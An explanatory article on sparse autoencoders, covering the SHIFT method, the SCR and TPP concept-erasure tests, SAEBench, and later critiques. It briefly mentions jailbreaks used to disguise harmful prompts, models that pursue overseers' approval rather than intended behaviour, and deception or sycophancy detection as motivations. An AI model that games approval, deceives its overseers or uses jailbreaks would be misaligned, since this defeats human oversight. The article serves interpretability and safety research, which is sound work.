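# Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda's concept-erasure tests of sparse autoencoders

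## Sparse autoencoders and the SHIFT method

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can understand. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of those directions seem to represent something recognisable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

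It is hard to measure how cleanly an SAE separates one concept from another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed two automated tests for this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Both are based on SHIFT, a method from earlier that year in which a person reads through an SAE's directions and removes those a classifier should not use.

### How an SAE works

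The basic design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation vector *x* by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The decoder multiplies what is left by a second matrix to produce an approximate copy of *x*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations that includes both tests, write this as

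$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of *h* is the activation of one latent, an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Each latent also has a fixed direction, its column in the decoder matrix, which the decoder adds back in proportion to the activation. The dictionary has many more latents than the model's activation vector has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SHIFT, used SAEs with 64 latents per dimension. On any one input, nearly all latents should have an activation of zero. The average number of nonzero latents per input is the SAE's L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

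Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, a stand-in for L0 that is easier to optimise. The coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. Neither term depends on concepts and training uses no labels, so any latent that tracks gender or grammatical number is a by-product of compressing activations this way.

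The copy is never exact. In their SAEs, Marks and colleagues found that the error made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. They kept it in the calculation as a separate term:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *f* is a latent's activation, *v* is its direction, *b* is a bias and ε is the part of the model's activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Including ε makes the two sides equal, so an experimenter can change one latent without changing the rest of the model's activation.

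A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present. Zero ablation means setting chosen latents to zero, letting the computation continue, and seeing what changes. It shows whether a classifier depends on a latent, whereas observing that the latent tends to be active on biographies of women shows only a correlation. Zero ablation is also a demanding test of an SAE because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out in *SAEBench*, it removes a concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found all the latents that carry it. By contrast, strongly amplifying a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

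### Why SAEs are hard to grade

There is no answer key. Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against the true list. Researchers mostly fell back on grading SAEs by the two things that training already optimises. For sparsity they reported L0. For reconstruction they often reported the "loss recovered":

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

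*H*orig is the language model's ordinary error at predicting the next token, *H*\* is its error when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation, and *H*₀ is its error when the activation is zeroed. A score of 1 means the swap did not increase the error, and 0 means the copy was no better than zeroing the activation.

An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still be useless for understanding the model. *SAEBench* gives the extreme example of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1. It could achieve perfect reconstruction with maximum sparsity by keeping a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, but it would then be just a lookup table.

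A milder version of the problem occurs in real SAEs. Suppose a model represents both "red" and "colour". Ideally, the SAE would have a latent for each, and both would be active on the word "red". But training rewards sparsity, and the SAE can activate one fewer latent on that word by learning one latent for "red" and another for "colour, except red". David Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. Reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so the usual scores improve. But ablating the apparent "colour" latent to remove colour leaves red behind.

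In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues argued for evaluating SAEs by how well they perform a task. They chose concept erasure, which means removing one concept from a model's internal representations while keeping those representations useful for everything else. Work on concept erasure goes back at least to 2016, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis to remove gender from word embeddings. Later methods include R-LACE and LEACE, and LEACE has an exact formula for erasing whatever a linear classifier could detect. These methods are supervised, meaning they need examples labelled for the concept to be erased.

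### What SHIFT was for

A classifier often learns a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not use. The standard remedies need data in which the cue and the correct label disagree, so that researchers can tell which one the classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues called such data "disambiguating" and were interested in cases where it does not exist. For instance, examples of different classes may always come from different sources, so that the source predicts the class every time. They also worried about language models trained on human feedback. If an overseer approves only of desirable behaviour during training, researchers cannot use the training labels to distinguish a model that aims at the behaviour from one that aims at the approval.

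They considered an unintended cue a problem because it is unintended, however well it predicts the label. A person can judge whether a cue is intended from its meaning, if they can understand what the classifier relies on. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) uses an SAE to break this down into parts a person can understand.

For a demonstration they used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for each person's profession and gender. The task is to predict the profession. From it they drew two sets:

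- an ambiguous set, containing only male professors and female nurses
- a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses

They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using only the ambiguous set. The spurious correlation between gender and profession is perfect in that set, so the labels don't distinguish which of the two the classifier is supposed to learn.

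### The procedure

SHIFT starts by finding the latents that matter to the classifier. For each latent *a* and input *x*, the quantity of interest is how much a metric *m* would change if the latent were zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

The metric can be the classifier's loss, the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. A large positive effect then means the classifier does worse without the latent.

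Computing each latent's effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) report that the original experiment used 16 SAEs, one on the model's embedding layer and three on each of the next five layers. At 64 latents per dimension, the SAEs had roughly half a million latents in total, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The estimate that needs the least compute multiplies the slope of the metric at the latent's current value by the distance to zero. They used a more accurate variant, integrated gradients, which takes the slope at ten points between the current value and zero. They added up each latent's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged over biographies, and kept the 67 latents whose effect passed a threshold.

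The ranking doesn't separate the latents that are relevant to profession from the rest of the 67, because on the ambiguous set a latent for gender and a latent for nursing both help the classifier and score well. The researchers therefore inspected each latent themselves. They looked at the passages of ordinary web and book text that activated it most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One latent, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and kept the other 12. The inspection used extra unlabelled text but no further labels or biographies.

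They then set the 55 latents to zero. As an optional last step, they retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data, with the latents still ablated. The ablation may have made the classifier worse at identifying professions, and retraining lets it recover using the information that remains.

### Results

Marks and colleagues scored every classifier on the balanced set, once against the profession labels and once against the gender labels. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about 50% of the time. "Worst group" in the table is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

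| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 82.5 | 55.0 | 63.1 |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.0 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 80.6 | 65.6 | 46.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

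The original classifier, shown in the first row, relied on gender more than its 61.9% accuracy suggests. Half of the balanced set consists of male professors and female nurses, for whom gender and profession give the same answer. The other half consists of female professors and male nurses, for whom they give opposite answers, so each prediction is right about either gender or profession but not both. From the first two columns, we can calculate that the classifier got the profession right for over 99% of the first half but only about a quarter of the second, where it followed gender the other three quarters of the time.

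Most of the improvement came from ablation, which raised profession accuracy by about 27 points and brought gender accuracy close to chance. Retraining added less than five points overall but raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 76.0% to 89.0%. Gender was still a perfect predictor of profession in the retraining data, but the classifier did not go back to using it, presumably because the latents that carried gender had been removed. The final profession accuracy of 93.1% matches the 93.0% of the classifier trained on balanced data, though worst-group accuracy is still about three points below that classifier's.

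The comparison rows help show whether the SAE and the human judgement each contributed to SHIFT's results. In one comparison, Marks and colleagues replaced the human judgement by ablating the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, which requires the gender labels that SHIFT does without. They intended this as an upper bound, but the human choices matched it on overall accuracy and beat it by 13 points on the worst group. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography only by how close its representation is to a list of chosen concepts, also needs no gender labels, but it did clearly worse than SHIFT.

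They had planned to run SHIFT on the model's own neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Using the gender labels to pick 55 neurons left gender accuracy at 65.6%. In this experiment, then, the SAE's features were easier for people to judge than the model's neurons.

The SHIFT demonstration is a single experiment on one pair of professions and a very small model. The paper presents SHIFT as working even "without knowing what the signals are ahead of time". The procedure allows for that, but the experiment did not really test it, because the people judging the latents had built the ambiguous set and knew that gender was the cue. Gender is also an easy cue to find in a biography, and critics later showed that deleting the gendered words works about as well. The experiment does support the narrower but still useful claim that someone who knows of an unwanted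 cue, and has no labelled data that isolates it, can remove most of its influence by reading a few dozen latents.

SHIFT could also be used to grade the SAE itself. If an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate latents, ablating the gender latents should leave the profession signal intact, and the repaired classifier should be accurate. If it mixes them, a person can't choose latents that remove gender without also damaging the profession signal, and accuracy will suffer. But a researcher comparing a hundred SAEs, or checking one repeatedly as it trains, would need somebody to judge dozens of latents every time, and two people might not agree. Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda therefore had to automate the judgement to turn SHIFT into a routine score.

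## The November 2024 paper and its two tests

Karvonen and Rager did this work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, which pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. Their co-authors were Marks, by then at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues presented the work as a poster, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference.

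Karvonen and colleagues used erasure tasks to grade SAEs, and they state that they were not trying to improve on existing methods of concept erasure. So they compared SAEs only with one another and did not run LEACE or any other dedicated method on the same data. A high score means that an SAE separates the tested concepts better than other SAEs do. The tests do not establish whether an SAE is a good tool for erasing concepts.

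The first test, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), measures whether ablating latents repairs a biased classifier. The paper often also calls this score SHIFT. The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), measures whether ablating one concept's latents harms the probe for that concept without harming the probes for other concepts.

### Choosing the latents

Both tests need an automatic way to find the latents that belong to a concept. Karvonen and colleagues first train a linear probe for the concept, then give each latent an attribution score:

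$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here *d* is the latent's decoder direction and *P* is the probe's weights. The first factor is how far one unit of the latent's activation pushes the probe towards "yes". The second is the latent's mean activation on texts with the concept, where "yes" is correct, minus its mean activation on texts without it.

Suppose a latent's average activation is 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men, and each unit of activation raises a "female" probe's output by 0.5. The latent's score is 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. A latent that averages 3.0 on both groups scores zero, however large its effect on the probe, because it shifts the output equally for both and can't help distinguish them.

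The original SHIFT experiment had to estimate effects from gradients because its latents were in many layers and affected the classifier through the rest of the model. In the new tests, the probe takes the SAE's output directly as its input. Ablating a latent subtracts its activation times *d* · *P* from the probe's output, so the score is exactly how much the ablation would narrow the average gap between the two kinds of text. With stored activations, the score can be calculated without running the language model again, and the whole evaluation takes seconds.

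Both tests ablate the top *N* latents. SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of their scores, because a latent that pushes towards "male" encodes gender just as much as one that pushes towards "female". TPP ranks them by the signed score so that it selects only latents that contribute to the class in question.

In an optional last step, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates each latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. It bases the rating on the five passages that most strongly activate the latent, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five tokens that the latent most promotes. Claude often gave 0 to latents that were in fact related, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. This threshold is low, because they told Claude to give 1 to latents with no directly related examples, only single tokens distantly connected to the concept's general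 domain.

They also labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at where Claude disagreed with them. After the revisions, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They regarded anything above 0.4 as reasonable. Claude was a rough substitute for the person in SHIFT, especially on gender, the cue that the original experiment set out to remove.

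### Spurious Correlation Removal

SCR starts like the SHIFT demonstration, with a probe trained on a biased set of male professors and female nurses. There are two ways to choose which latents to ablate. The method closer to SHIFT ablates the latents with the most influence on the biased probe, after Claude excludes those related to profession. The simpler method trains a second probe on gender itself and ablates the latents with the highest attribution to that probe. This requires gender labels, which Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT to do without, but that isn't a problem when the goal is only to evaluate an SAE.

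The score compares the improvement from ablation with the largest improvement available:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

All three accuracies measure how well a probe classifies the concept it should use, on balanced data. *A*base is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, *A*abl is its accuracy afterwards, and *A*oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that concept.

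On Pythia-70M, the biased probe for professors and nurses started at 72% on profession, and the best SAE raised it to 91%. The paper does not give the oracle's accuracy for this pair. If we assume 93%, which Marks and colleagues reported for a classifier trained on balanced data with the same model and professions, the score is

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.72}{0.93 - 0.72} = \frac{0.19}{0.21} \approx 0.90$$

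The ablation recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the bias. A score of 0 would mean that the ablation did not help, and a negative score would mean that it made the classifier worse.

The test works only if the biased probe has learned both cues. As in the SHIFT experiment, the two cues conflict for half of the balanced set, and there the gender and profession accuracies must average one half. If *s* is the probe's accuracy on the other half, where the cues agree, the average of the two accuracies over the whole set is

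$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 0.75$$

The paper's probes were all close to this limit. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last two columns show the best result from any SAE.

| Model and pair | Gender before | Profession before | Average before | Gender after | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 77 | 72 | 74.5 | 52 | 91 |
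| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 86 | 63 | 74.5 | 53 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 64 | 86 | 75 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 69 | 80 | 74.5 | 94 | 55 |

Ablation shifts the probe's accuracy from one concept to the other. A probe at 95% on gender and 50% on profession would have almost no profession signal, so removing gender would leave its accuracy near chance. SCR also omits SHIFT's optional retraining, which might have let the probe learn profession after the ablation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for pairs on which the probe reached at least 60% on both concepts.

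They also had to adjust the probe's training. On Gemma-2-2B, a much larger open model from Google, a large batch size left the probe below 55% accuracy on gender, and a smaller one gave a more even mix. A high learning rate made the strength and even the direction of the bias vary. An SCR score therefore depends partly on the probe's training. For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, the starting accuracy on profession was 72% in one of the paper's experiments and 59% in another.

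### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that researchers can deliberately correlate, which limits the choice of datasets. TPP only needs texts that fall into several classes, such as professions. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe per class to tell it from a random mix of the others. They then ablate the top latents for one class, measure every probe again, and repeat for each class. Ablating the dentist latents should make the dentist probe much less accurate without affecting the accountant probe.

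Write *A*ⱼ for the accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ for its accuracy after ablating the latents for class *i*. With Δ for the change in accuracy, after minus before, the paper's printed formula amounts to

$$\Delta_{i,j} = A_{i,j} - A_j, \qquad S_{\text{printed}} = \max_{i} \Delta_{i,i} - \max_{i \neq j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

This has the sign the wrong way round. Ablation lowers accuracy, so the first term is negative for a good SAE and the score comes out negative, although the paper treats higher scores as better. The formula matches the paper's explanation if we replace each change Δ with the damage, meaning accuracy before ablation minus accuracy after:

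$$D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}, \qquad S_{\text{TPP}} = \max_{i=j} D_{i,j} - \max_{i \neq j} D_{i,j}$$

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, likewise describes TPP as a gap in damage between the intended probe and the unrelated ones.

For an invented example, take three probes that each start at 95%. Their accuracies after each ablation are:

| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
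|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 65 | 93 | 91 |
| Dentist | 92 | 70 | 94 |
| Filmmaker | 93 | 92 | 75 |

The largest drop for an intended probe is 30 points, for accountants. The largest drop for any other probe is 4 points, for filmmakers when the accountant latents are removed. The score is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. The printed formula would give −0.19, so an SAE whose latents had no effect on any probe would score higher, at 0.

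A drawback of using maxima is that only the best-isolated class counts in the first term. If ablating the dentist and filmmaker latents had lowered their own probes' accuracy by only 5 points each, the score would still be 0.26. A month later, Karvonen and colleagues released the first version of SAEBench, which gave the formula with averages instead of maxima. With averages, the SAE in the table scores 0.225 and the worse one about 0.11.

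TPP also measures only the damage that its probes can detect. The ablated latents may encode much besides dentistry, and if none of the chosen classes depends on that other information, losing it doesn't change the score.

### Results

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of two designs on both models, using 200 million tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. Their "Standard" SAEs use the basic ReLU design. Their TopK SAEs keep only the *k* most active latents on each input, which sets L0 directly. For Gemma, they added JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. These zero any activation below a learned threshold.

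The texts came from Bias in Bios and from a set of Amazon reviews labeled by product category and sentiment. Karvonen et al. used the reviews only with Gemma, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying the product category.

There is no ground truth for judging SAEs, so there is none for judging a test of SAEs either. Karvonen and colleagues relied on sanity checks instead. A valid test's scores should rise as an SAE trains and peak at some intermediate sparsity.

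Their main experiments used layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with the judge and up to 50 ablated latents. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs beat the Standard ones on both tests, and their SCR scores peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100. Both scores rose during training on average. SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score in the first 10% of training, or 20 million tokens. TopK SAEs had reached 80% of their final TPP score by the same point, while Standard SAEs took 31% of training to reach 80%. The tests could help researchers catch a failing run early, but they may be worse at detecting improvements later in training.

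The comparison between TopK and Standard SAEs is the fairer one, because both had the same data and amount of training. In their December 2024 post on SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues warned that comparing the Gemma Scope SAEs with their own was "not apples to apples", because the training data differed and the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained for much longer. They also reported that their Standard SAEs had many dead latents, which never activate. If the Standard SAEs in the November paper had the same fault, the gap between them and the TopK SAEs is partly due to how they were trained, not only to their design.

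Using Claude as a judge changed the scores only modestly. Scores with and without it correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. Claude also rated most of the latents selected by the simpler SCR method as interpretable, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that this method was a good proxy for the one closer to SHIFT.

Karvonen et al. also reran the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, ablating gender latents in different parts of the model. In this table, the residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

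| SAEs used for ablation | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Standard, embedding and layers 0–4 (16 SAEs) | 88 |
| Standard, embedding only | 86 |
| Standard, layers 0–4 | 84 |
| Standard, layers 3–4 | 81 |
| Standard, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79 |
| TopK, layer 4, residual stream only (1 SAE) | 90 |

A single TopK SAE beat the full set of 16 Standard SAEs by two points, a margin that proves little without error bars. It also beat the Standard SAEs on the residual stream of layers 3 and 4 by 11 points, which is better evidence for the newer TopK design.

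An SAE on the embedding layer alone achieved 27 of the 29 points gained by the full set. That layer has one fixed vector per token, before the model has combined it with any other word, so most of the gender signal must come from individual words such as "she". An SAE can do well on this task by recognising those words, which makes success weak evidence of how SAEs handle concepts that a model has to work out from context.

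### Problems with the tests

Nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept, so there is no principled choice of *N*. Karvonen and colleagues increased *N* until they saw statistically significant differences between SAEs, and found that larger models needed a larger *N*. The tests' ability to differentiate SAEs is less impressive because the researchers had looked for an *N* that produced differences. Chanin later found that rankings at low and high *N* were inconsistent, so the choice of *N* also affects which SAEs appear better.

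The November paper also reports that the best sparsity level, measured by L0, differs significantly between the two tests, and it calls for further work on TPP. In December, Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP scores were usually better at higher L0, whereas SCR scores were generally best at an L0 between 20 and 200. They described this as confusing. If both tests measure how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, the best L0 should be roughly the same on each.

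Without the judge, one of the tests failed a basic check by giving a relatively good score to an untrained Standard SAE with random weights. The paper leaves unclear which test this was, because its text names TPP but refers to a figure captioned as showing SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attributed the score to the SAE's density. Its L0 was about 9,000, in a model whose activations have only 2,304 dimensions. That is roughly what chance would produce, since the SAE had 18,432 latents and ReLU lets through about half of all random values. With so many random directions, some presumably lie close to the one a probe uses, and ablating those changes the probe's answers.

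Claude can filter out such latents because they have no consistent meaning. For the Standard SAE, the scores with and without the judge began to correlate only once training had made the SAE sparser. The correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 are therefore not a good reason to drop the judge when an SAE is dense or barely trained.

On Gemma, SCR also differed from the SHIFT demonstration by removing profession instead of gender. Gemma's probes relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession latents to improve gender classification. With architects and journalists, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 69% to 94% while profession accuracy fell from 80% to 55%. This is still a fair test of an SAE, which needs separate latents for the two concepts whichever one the researcher removes. But it is not evidence that SAEs can remove gender bias from a profession classifier in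 a larger model, because the ablation removed the concept that such a classifier needs.

The mixed results concern how well the tests rank SAEs. At least one SAE succeeded on each test, and the paper compared SAEs with no other erasure method, so its results are not evidence that SAEs erase concepts poorly. It was less clear whether a higher score meant a better SAE. The tests could distinguish an old design from newer ones, but the results depended on *N*, the probe's training and which test a researcher chose. Karvonen and colleagues recommended using the tests only as additional evidence within a broader set of evaluations, with checks during training and across a range of sparsities.

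## SAEBench, a simpler baseline and DeepMind's decision in early 2025

When Karvonen and colleagues recommended using a broader set of evaluations, they were already building one, SAEBench. They released a trial version on 10 December 2024 and the full version in March 2025. That month, a critic showed that a much simpler method could match SHIFT on its original task, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced that it would put less effort into SAEs.

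### How SAEBench changed the tests

SAEBench has eight metrics, including SCR and TPP. Three others measure reconstruction, feature absorption and how well a language model can describe what activates a latent. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. The last two test whether changing some latents has only the intended effect. One tests whether this can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its knowledge of other subjects. The other, RAVEL, tests whether it can make a model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with the French language.

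Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six target sparsity levels. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data could not explain differences in score, as they might have in the earlier comparison with Gemma Scope.

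Scores with and without the language-model judge had correlated strongly, so SAEBench dropped it from SCR and TPP to avoid its cost and possible biases. This carried some risk, because in November the judge had kept a dense, untrained SAE from scoring well.

SCR now covers eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the spurious cue. The other four are pairs of Amazon product categories, such as books and CDs, with review sentiment as the spurious cue. TPP uses five professions and five product categories. Like the trial version, it uses averages instead of maxima, but the published formula still has the sign reversed.

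How many latents to ablate remained a matter of judgement. Karvonen and colleagues tried six values from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, few enough for a person to realistically inspect. The differences between types of SAE were similar from 5 to 50 but not at 500. After a one-off setup, SCR took about six minutes per SAE and TPP about two on a single consumer graphics card.

### What SAEBench found

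Matryoshka SAEs scored best on SCR. They train nested dictionaries together and require even the smallest to reconstruct the activation by itself. This pushes the first latents to represent general concepts and makes it harder for narrower latents to absorb them. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR, TPP and absorption. Their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK SAEs, so a researcher choosing by the usual scores would not have picked them.

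The ReLU design, which the November paper called Standard, did worse than every other type on both SCR and TPP. The original ReLU training had left many latents dead. Karvonen and colleagues had since improved it, but the gap remained. In December, ReLU SAEs had seemed to show less absorption than other types, but with the improved training they showed the most. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that dead latents had probably caused the earlier result.

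Most SAE types did worse on SCR as their dictionaries grew. Ablating 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which could explain part of the decline, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other numbers of ablated latents. Most types still declined. They suspect feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones, all of which must be found to remove the concept. They name Matryoshka as the only type that improved with size, although in one of their charts ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR, starting from the lowest scores of any type. DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also scored worse on SCR and TPP at larger sizes.

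These results are some evidence that SCR measures something real. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on the absorption test, which uses the first letters of words, not professions or gender. An SAE that keeps general concepts whole should do well on both. But the clearest SCR result so far comes from one layer of one model, and the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well. That may be right for some of the harder pairs, but a probe on the even smaller Pythia-70M distinguished professors from nurses with 93% accuracy.

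The TPP results were harder to explain. Unusually dense SAEs, with an L0 above 400, still had the best TPP scores, although researchers typically use an L0 of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with each active latent, which would make them harder to separate. If so, SCR scores should also have been best at high L0, but they weren't.

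They also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the model whose weights were still random. This check differs from the one in the November paper, where the SAE itself was untrained. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so its SAEs should score worse. They did on most metrics, including SCR, but on TPP they scored higher than the SAEs from the trained model.

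Karvonen and colleagues replied that this does not make TPP a bad test. They designed it to compare SAEs on the same model, and comparing scores across models may be misleading because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. On SAEBench's sparse-probing tasks, for instance, ordinary probes reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. That warning is fair, but the lower starting point doesn't explain the result. If chance is 50%, a probe that starts at 84% can lose at most 34 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 94% can lose 44, so a high TPP score should be harder to reach on the random model. One possible explanation is that a random model still carries information about which words are in the text. Its probes may rely on a few words specific to each profession, which an SAE could isolate easily.

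### Deleting the gendered words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post from March 2025, also focuses on individual words and argues that the professor-and-nurse task is too easy to validate SHIFT. The critic started from the finding that SAEs on the embedding layer alone account for most of the method's effect. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues had ablated, 10 were in that layer, and ablating only those worked better than ablating only the other 45.

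The critic then deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text, without using SAEs. The table compares the results on Pythia-70M, in percent.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| 10 embedding latents ablated | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 other latents ablated | 84 | 58.5 |
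| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | not given |

Deleting words worked as well as the full SHIFT procedure when the probe used layer 1, and it needed no SAE, inspection of latents or gender labels. The SHIFT classifier used layer 4, however, where the word-deletion probe was almost seven points worse than SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only the biased data would have no direct way to find out that layer 1 was better. But on a different model, the critic trained a probe directly on the word embeddings and reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model, let alone an SAE.

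The critic concluded that Bias in Bios is a bad place to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. The critic acknowledged promising results on harder datasets, including SAEBench's, but described them as still fairly artificial. A more convincing test would use SHIFT to build a better detector of deception, or to stop a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, from favouring flattery over correctness. One commenter on the post worried that SHIFT may have succeeded on this task only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever deleting words fails.

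Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected, which made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He did not think this undermined the reason for developing SHIFT. He had been impressed that, in the experiment, a person who knows about an unwanted cue could remove it without labelled data that isolates the cue. He knew of almost no other technique that could do this.

Deleting words also works when someone can list the words that make up the cue. The case for SHIFT therefore depends on cues that no list would capture. Marks's example is a model that repeats people's existing beliefs instead of giving its best estimate of what is correct, a habit with no obvious word to delete. Neither the original experiment nor the critic's tested such a cue, so it is unknown whether SHIFT would work on one.

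The objection is weaker against SCR, which can rank SAEs on a task even if another method works better, as long as better SAEs score higher on it. The four review pairs are probably a better test than the four profession pairs, because people express approval in many more ways than they indicate gender.

### DeepMind's study of harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know whether SAEs were the best tool for anything practical, and they reported their results in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already do something that simpler methods could not.

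They chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. The detector had to work out of distribution, on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to learn a spurious correlation than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the model's activations.

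Their training set had 4,046 prompts, with dangerous requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some dangerous requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless alterations that were not in the training set.

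The ordinary probes, trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 out of distribution. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to outperform the ordinary probes.

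To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that the probes could use every latent at once. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this reduced performance by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones. The reconstruction therefore lacked some of the information the probes needed.

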